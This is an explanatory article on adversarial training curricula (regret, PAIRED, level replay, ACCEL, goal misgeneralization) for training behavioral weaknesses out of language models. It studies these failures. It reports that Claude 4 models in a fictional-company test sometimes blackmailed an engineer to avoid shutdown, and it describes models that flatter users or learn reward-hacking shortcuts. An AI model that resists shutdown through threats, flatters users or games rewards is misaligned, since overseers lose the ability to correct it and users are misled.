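# Adversarial curricula for finding and training out a language model's behavioral weaknesses

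## Why the choice of training scenarios matters

An adversarial curriculum is an automatic procedure that chooses or writes training situations for a machine-learning system, aiming for those the system currently handles badly. In machine learning, a curriculum is any rule that decides what a system trains on and when. Researchers first developed these methods in simulated mazes and control tasks, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for what it does. Since 2024 they have used versions of the same methods to train language models. Much of that work concerns mathematics and puzzles, but some is meant to find the situations in which a model flatters, deceives or gives dangerous help, and to train the weakness out.

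Value training is the part of a language model's training that aims to shape how the model behaves (honesty, care, refusals), not what it can do. Developers often start from a written statement of the behavior they want, such as the document described in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) or Anthropic's constitution. Value training targets dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists ten bad dispositions that public benchmarks already measure, including sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and answering confidently when the model does not know.

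A developer can't train on a disposition directly, so they train on scenarios, each a prompt or a simulated user and situation, and hope that the tendency shifts everywhere else too. The result therefore depends heavily on which scenarios they choose.

In tests that gave Anthropic's Claude 4 models control of tools inside a fictional company, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether some part of the training had rewarded such behavior. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all the scenarios for training harmlessness had been plain chats without tools. When the team added tool definitions to those scenarios and varied the system prompts (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation), misbehavior in the tests fell substantially, even though the users' requests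 stayed the same and the tools didn't help answer them. This is a company's account of its own models, and the fix changed two things at once, but the result strongly suggests that having many training scenarios is not enough if they are poorly chosen.

### From a scenario to an update

In value training by reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly collect scenarios, let the model answer, score the answers and update the model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a compact version. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions to which some rule of a constitution applied. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b was given the constitution and answered the questions. The researchers used the compliant answers for a round of fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts. They then ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, which scored each response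 against stated criteria. Other pipelines skip reinforcement learning. *Open Character Training* (2025), for instance, trains on pairs of better and worse answers and then on texts in which the model reflects on itself.

The update rule in that reinforcement learning stage was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has become a common choice, and its arithmetic explains much of what follows. For each scenario the model produces a group of G answers, and the judge gives them scores r₁ to r_G. Each answer then receives an advantage:

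Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the judge passes or fails each of eight answers. If four pass, they each get an advantage of about +1 and the other four get about −1. If only one passes, it gets about +2.6 and the seven failures get about −0.4 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

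A scenario therefore contributes only when its group contains both successes and failures. With a success rate of p and G answers per group, the probability of this is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For eight answers, that is 99% at p = 0.5 and under 1% when the model fails once in a thousand tries. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that most of the usual methods, not just GRPO, learn nothing from questions a model always or never gets right. Even the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which gives hard prompts more weight, gets no gradient from a prompt when none of the sampled answers is correct.

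*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) measured GRPO runs in which 35.9% of groups were all wrong and 14.1% were all correct, so half the groups carried no signal from the reward. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Learning* that a fixed pool of problems also becomes less useful for training as the model masters it. Choosing harder prompts from the same pool helped little when *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tested it. All-correct groups fell to 6.8%, but all-wrong groups rose to 41.5%, so the share of mixed groups grew by only 1.7 percentage points.

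Those results come from tasks with checkable answers, but value training has the same problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on harmful requests with a pass/fail safety score, and half of the eight-answer groups were entirely unsafe. GRPO gives such a group zero advantage, the same as it gives a group of eight safe answers. A zero signal can also do harm, because GRPO often runs with an added bonus for varied output, which still applies when the safety signal is zero. In these runs, the unsafe answers on difficult prompts stayed frequent and grew more diverse.

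A judge that grades answers on a scale, rather than passing or failing them, makes exact ties rarer but does not remove the difficulty. Each answer's advantage is relative to the other answers, so if all eight are flattering, the update will reward the ones that flatter slightly less.

### Levels, returns and regret

The terms used here for choosing scenarios come from the maze work. A level is one configuration of a training environment, such as a maze layout, and a scenario is the equivalent for a language model. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to different answers. The return is the total reward a policy collects in a level or scenario.

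The simplest way to choose levels, and the usual baseline, is domain randomization, which draws them at random from a fixed distribution regardless of what the agent can do. In an example from *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021), an agent trained on mazes with randomly scattered blocks could not find its way through a simple layout of four rooms. Scattered blocks seldom line up into a wall, so the agent had hardly ever needed to walk around one. Random draws could have produced the four-room layout, but this was very unlikely.

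One could instead train an adversary to build the levels on which the agent's return is lowest. It soon discovers that the surest way to a low return is a maze with no path to the goal, and from such a maze the agent learns nothing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed to go by regret, the best achievable return in a level minus the return the current policy gets:

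regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

In this formula, θ is the level, U(π, θ) is the average return of the current policy π on it, and π* is the best possible policy for that level. An unsolvable maze has a regret of zero because no policy can do better than the current one.

A rival measure leaves the best policy out. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on a level. It peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and drops to zero at both ends. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, rank levels by it, on the argument that levels an agent sometimes solves offer the most expected improvement. (Usage varies: *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the name "learnability" to the chance of a mixed group.)

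### Five scenarios and their scores

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot faces five scenarios, with returns scaled so that the best possible answer to an ordinary request earns 1 and a failure earns 0.

In scenario A, a user asks whether a common myth is true, and the model always answers correctly. In B, the scoring rule is broken. The judge requires a firm diagnosis of a rash but also fails any diagnosis made without an examination, so no answer can score above 0. In C, a user disputes a correct answer, and the model keeps its answer half the time. In D, a user asks for an opinion on a hopeless business plan. The model praises the plan every time, although a kind and honest answer would score 1. In E, a user asks how much of a medicine is safe for a child, and the model gets it wrong once in 1,000 tries.

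| Scenario | Success rate | Best return | Average return | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mastered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: succeeds half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D: always fails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E: fails once in 1,000 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | about 0.001 |
| E, if the failure costs 500 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.001 |

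A rule that picks the scenario with the lowest return cannot separate the broken scenario B from the flattery in D, because both average 0. Learnability also gives D a score of zero, the same as the mastered scenario and the impossible one. Of these measures, only regret ranks D first. The others fail to single out a thoroughly bad disposition like the one in D, where the model does the wrong thing every time and its own answers give no indication of a better one.

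That last point is also a problem for regret, whose value for D is 1 only if someone knows that a good answer exists. Faro and colleagues select puzzles for language models by an estimate of regret. They take 1 if any sampled answer succeeded, or 0 if none did, and subtract the share that succeeded. This estimate is zero for D, which is sensible because GRPO can't learn from a problem the model never solves. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) makes the corresponding point about behavior: GRPO can reinforce only what the model already generates with some consistency. So once D is found, the good answer has to come from somewhere else. Chen and colleagues supplied safe reference answers for the Qwen3-8B model to imitate alongside the reinforcement learning, and the share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 24% to 50%.

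E is hard to find for a different reason. The model fails there so rarely that eight sampled answers will contain no failure 99% of the time, and then E looks exactly like the mastered scenario A. A tester would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure once. Across a million such conversations, the model would fail about a thousand times.

Suppose that the wrong dose can kill, and that the scoring reflects this by putting a failure 500 points below a success instead of 1. The average return drops to 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−499) = 0.5, and the regret rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the same as for C. Learnability stays the same because p(1 − p) depends only on how often the model fails, not how badly. Regret has this advantage only if the scores reflect severity. A pass/fail judge deducts 1 point for every failure, however much it would harm the child.

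Some popular shortcuts drop both kinds of weakness. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system for reasoning models, samples extra prompts and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong. This saves effort on A and B, but it also always discards D and nearly always discards E. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training toward a narrow band of medium difficulty, and instead gives harder prompts more samples. More samples would help with a scenario the model gets right once in fifty tries, but not with D as long as the model never produces the honest answer.

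Consistent bad dispositions and rare, severe failures are both worth training out, and the rule for choosing scenarios largely determines whether training addresses them. Researchers have proposed five approaches. The first is to train on the scenarios with the highest regret, meaning the widest gap between how well the model does and how well it could do. The second is to prefer scenarios in which the model succeeds only sometimes, because only those produce a training signal. Advocates of the third distrust any single score of difficulty, so they search widely and collect as many different kinds of failure as they can. The fourth is to train two models against each other, so that one learns to write prompts that make the other misbehave and the other learns to withstand them. The fifth is to train on principles and the reasons behind them, in situations far from the known failures.

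## Training on the levels with the highest regret

A developer can usually describe the kinds of situation an agent might meet, but can't list them all or say how often each will come up. Dennis and colleagues pointed out that decision theorists had long studied choices like this, where the likelihood of each outcome is unknown, as "decisions under ignorance". In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Dennis and colleagues turned this rule into a way of training agents. They called the general problem unsupervised environment design, which means automatically adapting the distribution of training levels to the current agent.

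They suggested a use for the method beyond mazes. Many of the risks of AI, they wrote, come from a system acting unexpectedly in a situation its designer had not considered, and generating challenging situations automatically might expose such cases before anyone deploys the system.

### What the level designer should aim for

The formal setting is an underspecified decision process:

M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

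Most of these symbols describe any reinforcement learning task. A is the set of actions, S the set of states and O the set of things the agent can observe. T gives the probabilities of the next state, I determines what the agent observes in each state, and R is the reward. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. The new symbol is Θ, the set of parameters that the developer leaves open. Setting them to a particular value θ produces one level. In a maze, θ specifies where the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point are. The parameters can also change during an episode, as when θ is a sequence of forces applied to a robot's joints.

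A training method then needs a rule for picking θ given the current policy. Domain randomization treats all levels as equally likely, which follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Picking the level with the lowest return follows Abraham Wald's maximin principle, which judges an option by its worst outcome. Picking the level with the highest regret follows Savage's minimax regret principle.

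Dennis and colleagues use two examples to show how these rules can select different policies. In both, a success scores between 75 and 100 and a failure between −1 and 0. The first example has two levels, and no policy succeeds on the second. Policy A scores 0 on both levels, while policy B scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin selects A because its worst score is 0 and B's is −1, even though A fails on both levels. Minimax regret selects B because its largest regret is 1, while A's is 100.

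The other example has five levels. A cautious policy scores 75 on all of them, and five specialists each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. A specialist averages 80, so training on random levels favors a policy that fails on a fifth of them. Minimax regret favors the cautious policy, because its largest regret is 25 and a specialist's is 100. The rule gives up some average performance to avoid a bad failure, regardless of how often each level comes up.

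An adversary that only minimizes return ends up producing unsolvable levels, because even a hard solvable level keeps the return low only until the agent learns it. Dennis and colleagues observed this with a simulated hopping robot. The adversary applied extra torque to the robot's joints, limited at first to a tenth of the robot's own strength and raised to full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the adversary that minimized return drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of the run. An adversary that maximized regret kept the task feasible without such tuning.

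Besides ruling out impossible levels, regret can favor the easier of the levels that an agent still fails. The maze reward in the paper was 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit). With a limit of 250 steps, a perfect agent would earn 0.91 on a maze that takes 25 steps and 0.28 on one that takes 200. If the trained agent fails both, its regret is higher on the short maze. The adversary therefore does best by building the easiest maze that the agent still fails, and must build a harder one once the agent has learned it. Jaques and Dennis present the resulting curriculum, which goes from easy to hard without anyone scheduling it, as the method's main attraction. This ordering depends on the bonus for speed, because if every success earned the same reward, the agent would have equal regret on all the solvable mazes it always fails.

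### The minimax regret guarantee

The choice of levels can be written as a game between the agent, which picks a policy π, and an adversary, which picks a distribution Λ over levels:

min over π of max over θ of regret(π, θ)

Whatever one side gains, the other loses. Ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to train the agent for its part. The best achievable return on a level doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so raising the agent's return on that level lowers its regret by the same amount.

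A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues use the minimax theorem for zero-sum games to prove that the agent's policy at such a point is a minimax regret policy, one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. Written out, the argument is short. Since the adversary can't do better, the average regret on the levels it picks must equal the highest regret that π has on any level. Since the agent can't do better either, any other policy π′ has at least as much average regret on those same levels, and an average never exceeds a maximum. So:

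max regret of π = average regret of π under Λ ≤ average regret of π′ under Λ ≤ max regret of π′

Since this holds for every π′, no policy has a smaller worst case than π.

A second theorem gives conditions under which a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level, meaning every level where success is possible. Every outcome must be clearly a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the spread of scores within either class. There must also be a single policy that succeeds on every solvable level. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, because its outcome on each level is in the same class as the best policy's. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it can't be a minimax regret policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*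 (2026) still introduces the field with this guarantee.

The equivalent in value training would be a model that behaves acceptably in every scenario where an acceptable answer exists, even if users rarely bring it up. Neither domain randomization nor an adversary that minimizes return offers a similar guarantee, so the assumptions behind this one matter.

First, the two sides have to reach the equilibrium. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the theory doesn't guarantee training will get there, and agents that learn against each other often don't converge.

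The regret also has to be exact, which requires knowing the best achievable return on every level. One method, FARR, approximates that return by training a new policy on each level it evaluates. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this requires a lot of compute when a task takes many steps to learn, so a fixed amount of compute allows either good estimates or many levels.

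The adversary must also be able to produce every level that matters. The maximum in the formula is taken only over the levels in Θ, so the theorem doesn't cover levels that the developer's parameters can't express. Jiang and colleagues warn that choosing those parameters well can be very difficult.

The theorem about success also assumes that one policy can succeed on every solvable level, which is false if two levels look identical to the agent but require opposite actions. Its scoring condition is strict, and the maze reward described above does not meet it. Successes score from 0.1 to 1 and failures score 0, so the spread among successes is nine times the gap between the lowest success and a failure. An agent could minimize its largest regret under that reward and still fail some solvable mazes that take a long time to cross. The guarantee is best read as a reason to aim at regret, and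 evidence that the methods work has to come from experiments.

### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

Dennis and colleagues called their algorithm PAIRED, for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It trains three neural networks at once. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train. The adversary builds the levels. The antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels as the protagonist, and PAIRED uses its score as an estimate of the best achievable return.

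In the maze experiments, each round starts with the adversary placing the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks, one at a time, inside a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Both agents then play the finished maze several times. The algorithm estimates regret as

regret ≈ best antagonist return − average protagonist return

If the antagonist's returns are 0, 0.6 and 0.8 and the protagonist's are 0, 0 and 0.3, the regret estimate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The adversary's update makes high-regret mazes more likely. The antagonist learns to raise the estimate and the protagonist to lower it, either directly or by training on ordinary reward.

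The regret estimate can be wrong because the antagonist is also still learning. When neither agent can solve a hard but solvable maze, the estimate is zero, just as it is for an impossible maze. The equilibrium result therefore holds in full only if the adversary and the antagonist jointly find their best response to the protagonist. Without that coordination, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, since it could always copy the antagonist's policy. This is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. They tried to strengthen the comparison by replacing the fixed antagonist with the best member of a population of agents. The resulting agents still beat the baselines on the complex mazes but did worse than the original version, perhaps because the adversary no longer had a constant partner to coordinate with.

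Early training is fragile for a similar reason. In an alternative design, the adversary chose the contents of each grid cell in turn. Agents trained this way could solve mazes with an average path length of only about 2, compared with about 15 for the design in the paper. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind mostly produces impossible mazes, which teach the agents nothing and leave the adversary without a regret signal to learn from.

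On mazes designed by people, which none of the agents had seen, PAIRED's agents solved a spiral called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and a branching layout called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against the adversary that minimized return solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained by domain randomization solved neither. These figures come from five training runs with ten trials each. In a follow-up on web navigation, Jaques and Dennis report that an improved version of PAIRED achieved a 75% success rate on standard tasks, four times the rate of the strongest rival curriculum.

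The maze comparison favored PAIRED, however. Jiang and colleagues later noted that its adversary could place 50 blocks, while the domain randomization baseline placed only 25. When they gave both methods 50, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. Random levels with 50 blocks contain enough walls and corridors for an agent to learn to get around most mazes. Much of PAIRED's original advantage may therefore have come from the wider range of levels it could build.

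### Prioritized level replay: keeping the best random levels

Training a network to build levels may not be necessary. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) left the building to a random generator and adapted only the choice of which levels to revisit. The algorithm stores the levels it has tried, along with a score for how much the agent could still learn from each. At the start of each episode, it either draws a new level or replays a stored one. A stored level's chance of being next is

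P_replay = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_staleness

P_score favors levels with high scores, and P_staleness favors those the agent has not played for a long time, whose scores may be out of date because the agent has changed since. The constant ρ sets the balance between the two. When the set of training levels is finite, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) increases the share of episodes spent on replay as the agent plays more of the set.

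This worked well in practice but had no theory behind it. Jiang and colleagues supplied one by treating the algorithm as a game with two teachers, one of which replays high-regret levels while the other serves random ones. Let p be the share of training that comes from the regret-maximizing teacher, and let returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the best possible value by at most

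2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

If returns run from 0 to 1 and half the training is on random levels, this bound is 1, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. The problem is real, not just an artifact of a loose proof. In a game constructed to show it, an agent that trains half the time on random levels ends up with a worst-case regret of about 0.75 where 0.5 was possible, because a small gain on the many ordinary levels outweighs the performance it gives up on the critical ones.

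Their remedy was to stop training the agent on new random levels. In robust prioritized level replay, the agent still plays each new random level, but only so that the algorithm can score it. If the score is high enough, the level replaces a lower-scoring one in the store. The agent's policy changes only after a replayed level, so with a replay rate of one half it learns from half its experience.

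The original score was the average size of the errors in the agent's own predictions, which need not have much to do with regret. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with one of two estimates that they considered closer to regret. Both use the agent's value function V(s), its learned prediction of the return it will still collect from state s. Positive value loss is

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ , 0 )

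where δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

Here T is the length of the episode and rₖ is the reward at step k. The term δₖ measures how much better things turned out at that step than the agent had predicted. The inner sum adds these differences from step t to the end of the episode, and the constant λ controls how much the later ones count. The maximum sets negative sums to zero. A high score therefore means that the agent has just done better on the level than it predicted, which suggests that it can improve further. However, the score is biased because it depends entirely on what the current policy happened to do.

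Maximum Monte Carlo compares the prediction with the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) )

Suppose the agent once finished a maze with a return of 0.9 and now predicts 0.3 on average. The score is the difference, 0.6. If the best possible return is 0.95 and the prediction is accurate, the true regret is 0.65, so the estimate is close. The estimate is no longer close on a level the agent has never solved, because R_max is 0 and the score falls to 0 once the agent learns to predict a return of 0. Positive value loss also falls to 0, because the return never exceeds the prediction. *TRACED* (2025) describes both formulas as proxies, which methods use because the best policy is unknown in complex environments. Rutherford and colleagues argued that such scores mostly track the success rate.

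The proxies still worked better than PAIRED's antagonist. Jiang and colleagues trained each method ten times on mazes of up to 25 blocks, for 250 million steps, and tested the agents on eight unfamiliar kinds of maze. The average return, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.6 for the robust version, 0.5 for the original version, 0.4 for domain randomization, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for the adversary that minimized return. The robust version reached 0.7 with twice as many steps, which gave it as many updates as the original version. On the layout called Maze, it scored 0.6, while domain randomization and PAIRED both scored 0.0.

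The pattern was the same in a car-racing game with 20 test tracks copied from Formula One. The robust version averaged 534 points, the original 408, domain randomization 341 and PAIRED 19. Jiang and colleagues also tried using PAIRED's adversary as the generator in place of random levels. This improved on plain PAIRED but scored only 0.4 in the mazes and 293 in the car racing, below the robust version with a random generator. PAIRED and its variants needed about 160 hours of computing for a maze run, compared with 100 for the replay methods. On these tasks, picking the best of many random levels was a better way to find high regret than training a network to build levels.

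### ACCEL: editing the levels that worked

As the number of parameters grows, random search becomes less and less likely to find a level that is just beyond the agent's current ability. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, an algorithm that adds a step inspired by evolution to robust prioritized level replay. Each time the agent has trained on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few small random changes to that level. In a maze, it might add a block, remove one or move the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL adds the level to the store if its positive value loss is high enough.

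This relies on similar levels having similar regret, so that a small edit to a high-regret level usually leaves its regret high. Over dozens of generations, these edits can turn empty rooms into intricate mazes that a random generator would almost never produce. The equilibrium guarantee still holds because the agent still learns only from replayed levels.

Parker-Holder and colleagues compared the methods on 12 unfamiliar kinds of maze and in a simulation of a two-legged walker crossing stairs, pits, stumps and rough ground. The walking figures are average returns over six test terrains, and a return of about 300 counts as solving a terrain.

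| Method | Mazes solved | Walking return |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary that minimizes return | 5% | −6.3 |
| PAIRED | 39% | −2.9 |
| Domain randomization | 62% | 61.1 |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 71% | 102.5 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 88% | 140.9 |
| ACCEL, starting from easy levels | 90% | 202.8 |

The maze results for PAIRED and the return-minimizing adversary come from earlier experiments by Jiang and colleagues. Those agents received about 50% more updates, so the comparison, if anything, favors these two methods. In a much larger maze of 51 by 51 cells, ACCEL succeeded 53% of the time and robust prioritized level replay 25%, while the other methods failed. At 101 by 101 cells, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8%.

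The two ACCEL rows help separate the effect of editing from that of starting with easy levels. The easy start added almost nothing in the mazes, but it accounted for roughly three-fifths of ACCEL's lead over robust prioritized level replay in the walking task. Many of the random terrains in that task were too hard to be useful, and agents that trained on them may have learned to avoid falling, which carried a heavy penalty, instead of learning to walk. Editing itself also mattered. In a shorter maze experiment, replacing the edits with additional random levels cut the share of mazes solved from 79% to 58%. An editor trained with reinforcement learning to maximize the score reached 74%, no better than random edits.

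An earlier system, POET, also evolved walking terrains, but it trained a population of specialist agents alongside them. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that ACCEL generated terrains of comparable difficulty with under 0.5% of POET's simulation steps, while training a single agent. On six terrain types that POET's specialists had mastered, this agent's average success rate ranged from 0 to 12%, though it faced a new random version each time and each specialist had faced only one version.

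The store of levels can also lose variety. In a task with lava tiles, with a smaller store and no new random levels, the descendants of ten original levels took up more of the top places, and the agent did worse on the test levels. Parker-Holder and colleagues expected larger design spaces to need a way to keep the levels varied.

### A broader test on walking robots

The developers of the winning method ran each of these comparisons, most of them in a handful of small environments. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, with the same learning algorithm throughout and five runs for each combination. Eight parameters, such as slope, stair height and gap width, defined the terrain. Both ACCEL and robust prioritized level replay used positive value loss as their score.

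No curriculum was best for every robot and set of test levels. For each combination, Gilewicz and colleagues formed a top group from the best method and all those not significantly below it. ACCEL was in 11 of the 20 top groups, and plain domain randomization was in none. PAIRED reached the top group only on one robot, Spot, where all 14 methods were within 3.8 percentage points of each other on the main set of random levels. It had also used twice as much simulation as the others because of its second agent.

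The most frequent member, in 13 groups, was a much simpler curriculum that roboticists already use and that doesn't require estimating regret. It moves the robot to harder terrain when at least half of its attempts succeed and to easier terrain when the robot travels too short a distance.

Much of the advantage on random terrain came from training on easy levels, whether or not a curriculum selected them. On the Go1 robot, domain randomization over the full range of terrain succeeded on 35% of moderately difficult random levels. Restricting it to easy terrain raised that to 62%, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 46% for robust prioritized level replay. On structured terrain that none of the methods had trained on, such as regular staircases and trenches, ACCEL succeeded more often than training only on easy terrain (45% versus 39%).

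## Using regret to stop a model learning the wrong goal

The comparisons in mazes and on rough ground measured skill, but an agent can do well on such tests while pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) called this goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In the best-known example, an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end.

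Language models also learn the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every reward was correct, but the model learned to choose by position. This can also happen without reinforcement learning. In *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the language model Gopher learned a task from a few examples in its prompt and then asked redundant questions.

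In value training, a model might mostly see conversations in which the honest answer also pleases the user. It could learn to be honest or learn to please, and its scores would hardly show which it had learned.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case that regret curricula can prevent a model from learning the wrong goal. The paper also notes that a curriculum that only improves skill isn't enough, because an agent with the wrong goal would use the extra skill to pursue that goal.

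### Levels that separate the two goals

The running example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The true goal is "go to the cheese", but the mouse could instead learn the proxy goal "go to the corner", which earns almost the same reward. If the cheese is somewhere else after deployment, a mouse with the proxy goal will still navigate the maze skillfully, but it will go to the empty corner.

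Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort levels by whether they can reveal the difference between the proxy goal and the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so pursuing the proxy optimally loses no reward. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, but not all, because walls can make the cheese unreachable.

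The danger arises when the mix of levels changes between training and deployment. If α is the share of distinguishing levels in training and β is their share in deployment, the worrying case is α close to 0 and β close to 1.

### Why an average can hide the failure

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return over the training levels, and in practice it stops somewhat short of the optimum. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, some policy π satisfies both of these conditions:

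U(π, training) ≥ best training return − ε

U(π, deployment) < best deployment return − βC

This policy is also perfectly optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, so it fails by competently doing the wrong thing.

On each distinguishing level, the policy constructed in the proof follows a proxy-optimal policy that falls more than C short. On every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal policy, which by definition is also optimal for the true goal. In training, it therefore loses return on only a share α of the levels, and at most 1 on each, so its average loss is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

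For example, suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 2% of the optimum. A mouse that fails all of those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, half the permitted shortfall, so training can stop with this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the same mouse can fail every time.

A regret-maximizing adversary would choose only the 1% of levels on which the mouse fails. If a perfect mouse scores 1 on those levels, the average regret is 1, which is 50 times the permitted shortfall, so training has to continue.

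The second theorem turns this into a guarantee. If the largest regret of π is within ε of the smallest achievable, then for any mix of levels in deployment

U(π, deployment) ≥ best deployment return − ε

The average regret in deployment can't exceed the largest regret on any level, which is at most ε above the smallest achievable maximum. That smallest maximum is zero because the theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally on every level.

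This works without anyone knowing what the proxy goal is. If the regret the adversary finds falls slightly short of the maximum, the shortfall is added to ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible mix of levels must be an approximate minimax regret policy.

The two theorems are not an even comparison. The first shows that misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely, and an ε of 0.02 is a much stricter requirement on the worst level than on the average. Ordinary training could also bring the loss on the distinguishing levels below 0.02, but if those levels make up 1% of training, it would have to get within 0.0002 of the best average.

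The guarantee also depends on what a shortfall of ε means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that distance from the optimum cannot separate a merely suboptimal outcome from a catastrophic one. They propose comparing performance with the value of deploying no agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. By this measure, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm but does not cause a catastrophe. A developer who relies on the regret bound would have to scale the returns so that every catastrophe lowers the return by far more than ε.

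### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds, each 13 by 13 cells with randomly placed walls. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed to learn the true goal.

| World | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | 10% |
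| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. A mouse that values keys for their own sake behaves almost correctly when keys are scarce, but when they are plentiful, it makes long detours to gather them all before it gets to the chests.

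Domain randomization, robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL all drew their new training levels from a mix in which the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100% for comparison. In the main experiments, ACCEL could edit a level by moving walls or the mouse's starting point but not the cheese, so it could make variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

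Each of the two regret-based methods ran with two estimates of regret. The practical estimate, similar to Maximum Monte Carlo, subtracted the agent's current average return on a level from its highest return so far on that level. The exact estimate replaced the highest achieved return with the best possible return, which a program calculated by solving the maze. For Keys and Chests, the program checked 21,600 orders of collection for each level.

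When distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of training than the table shows, agents trained by domain randomization still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels they did badly but scored highly by the proxy goal, so they had learned a coherent wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that a 2% share was enough to prevent this failure in the coin game, so the threshold depends on the task.

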